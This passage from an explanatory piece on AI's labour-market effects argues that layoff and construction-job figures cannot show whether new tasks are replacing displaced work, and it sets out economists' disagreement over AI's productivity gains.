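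The 208,000 layoffs are therefore a rough, partial measure of displacement, and the 319,000 construction jobs do not measure reinstatement. Even if both figures were exact, a surplus of 111,000 jobs would not show that new tasks were replacing the ones AI had taken over. Showing that would require evidence that occupations AI has created or changed are growing, and that laid-off workers are finding jobs in them.

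Economists also disagree about the size of the productivity effect. Acemoglu wrote in 2024 that, given the tasks AI models were meant to perform, it was "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains". Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the Stanford study of young workers, sees potential for massive gains, according to *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026). AI models have become much more capable since 2024, and Carollo and colleagues note that the models can complete ever longer software tasks. That could enlarge both the productivity effect and the displacement effect, so knowing that models are improving isn't enough to predict whether employment will rise or fall.
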